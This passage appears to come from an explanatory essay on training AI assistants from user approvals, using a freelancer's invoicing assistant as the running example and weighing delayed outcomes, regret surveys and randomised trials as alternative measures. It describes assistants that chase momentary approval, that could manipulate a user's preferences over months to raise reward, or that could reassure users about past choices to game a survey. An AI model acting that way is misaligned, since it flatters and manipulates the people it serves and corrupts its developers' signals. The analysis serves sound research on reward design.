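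Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and the versions they used were not the o3 that OpenAI released. Their grader was also a program, whereas an assistant trained on approvals is graded by its user. The user gives that grade with a click, perhaps after looking at an invoice for five seconds, and before having to deal with the client. The experiment did not test whether the tendency carries over to such an assistant. If it does, the assistant would favor what the user approves in the moment over what serves the user afterwards.

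### Other measures of benefit

A developer could wait and measure what happened after the approval. For a late fee, that might mean checking whether the client paid and was still offering work six months later. This would correct the preference for receipts in the earlier example, because £5 would count for more than £1. It would miss benefits that leave no record, such as a friendship with an editor, and it would be slow for a company that retrains every two hours. Many other things affect whether a client stays. A six-month measure also gives the assistant six months in which influencing the freelancer could increase its reward, so by Carroll and colleagues' reasoning it may remove some incentives and create others.

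A regret survey would show the freelancer ten of his answers a week later, including some refusals, along with anything the assistant had left out, and ask whether he would answer the same way again. This could identify invoices he approved only because he hadn't heard about the late fee. It would not detect a change in what he wants, because if he has come to like product reviews, he won't regret approving them. People who are tired of the assistant's questions may also skip the survey. If the developer used the answers as a reward, the assistant could gain by reassuring the freelancer about past decisions, so surveys are safer as a check on training than as part of it.

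Neither method shows what would have happened without the proposal. A developer could measure this by randomising when the assistant speaks, as health apps do. Suppose an assistant finds 2,000 unbilled articles across all its users and tells users about a random half. Within a month, users bill for 900 of those and for 700 of the others without a reminder. The approval log would contain 900 invoices, but the assistant's reminders caused only about 200 of them.

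Tang and colleagues add that the developer needs to record how likely the assistant was to speak at each moment. If it speaks only one time in ten in some situation, each time it does speak has to count as ten. They would allow such experiments only where it is ethical and safe to withhold help, which rules out withholding a warning that the newspaper closes its books in an hour.

Randomising also needs an agreed outcome, which, as An noted, a general assistant lacks. An average can hide harm to a small group, such as the 2% of users in Williams and colleagues' experiment. If 98% of people gain £1 from a kind of proposal and 2% lose £10, the average is still a gain of 78p. Slow changes in what people want are even harder to detect, because when a user gets some proposals and not others, the effects of each carry over into the next. To detect them, the developer would have to give whole groups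 of users different assistants for months.

The most direct remedy is to exclude approvals from the training that determines which matters the assistant raises and how it words them. A yes would then only permit the action. Tang and colleagues similarly treat acceptance as something to interpret rather than a reward to maximise automatically. The assistant would learn the user's preferences from instructions, such as "don't suggest software".

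Approvals could still influence the assistant even if it isn't trained on them. A developer who tests two versions and releases the one with more approvals is selecting for approval. An assistant that can read its own message history may also infer which wording got approved last time. But if the assistant learns nothing from the freelancer's refusals, it will keep proposing things he has turned down forty times.

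If the developer let refusals reduce how often the assistant raises a subject, but kept approvals from affecting its wording, it would soon stop proposing late fees, because he refuses 60% of them. Those proposals are worth the most to him. He could tell the assistant to keep proposing late fees whatever he answers, but only because he already knows that his contracts allow them.
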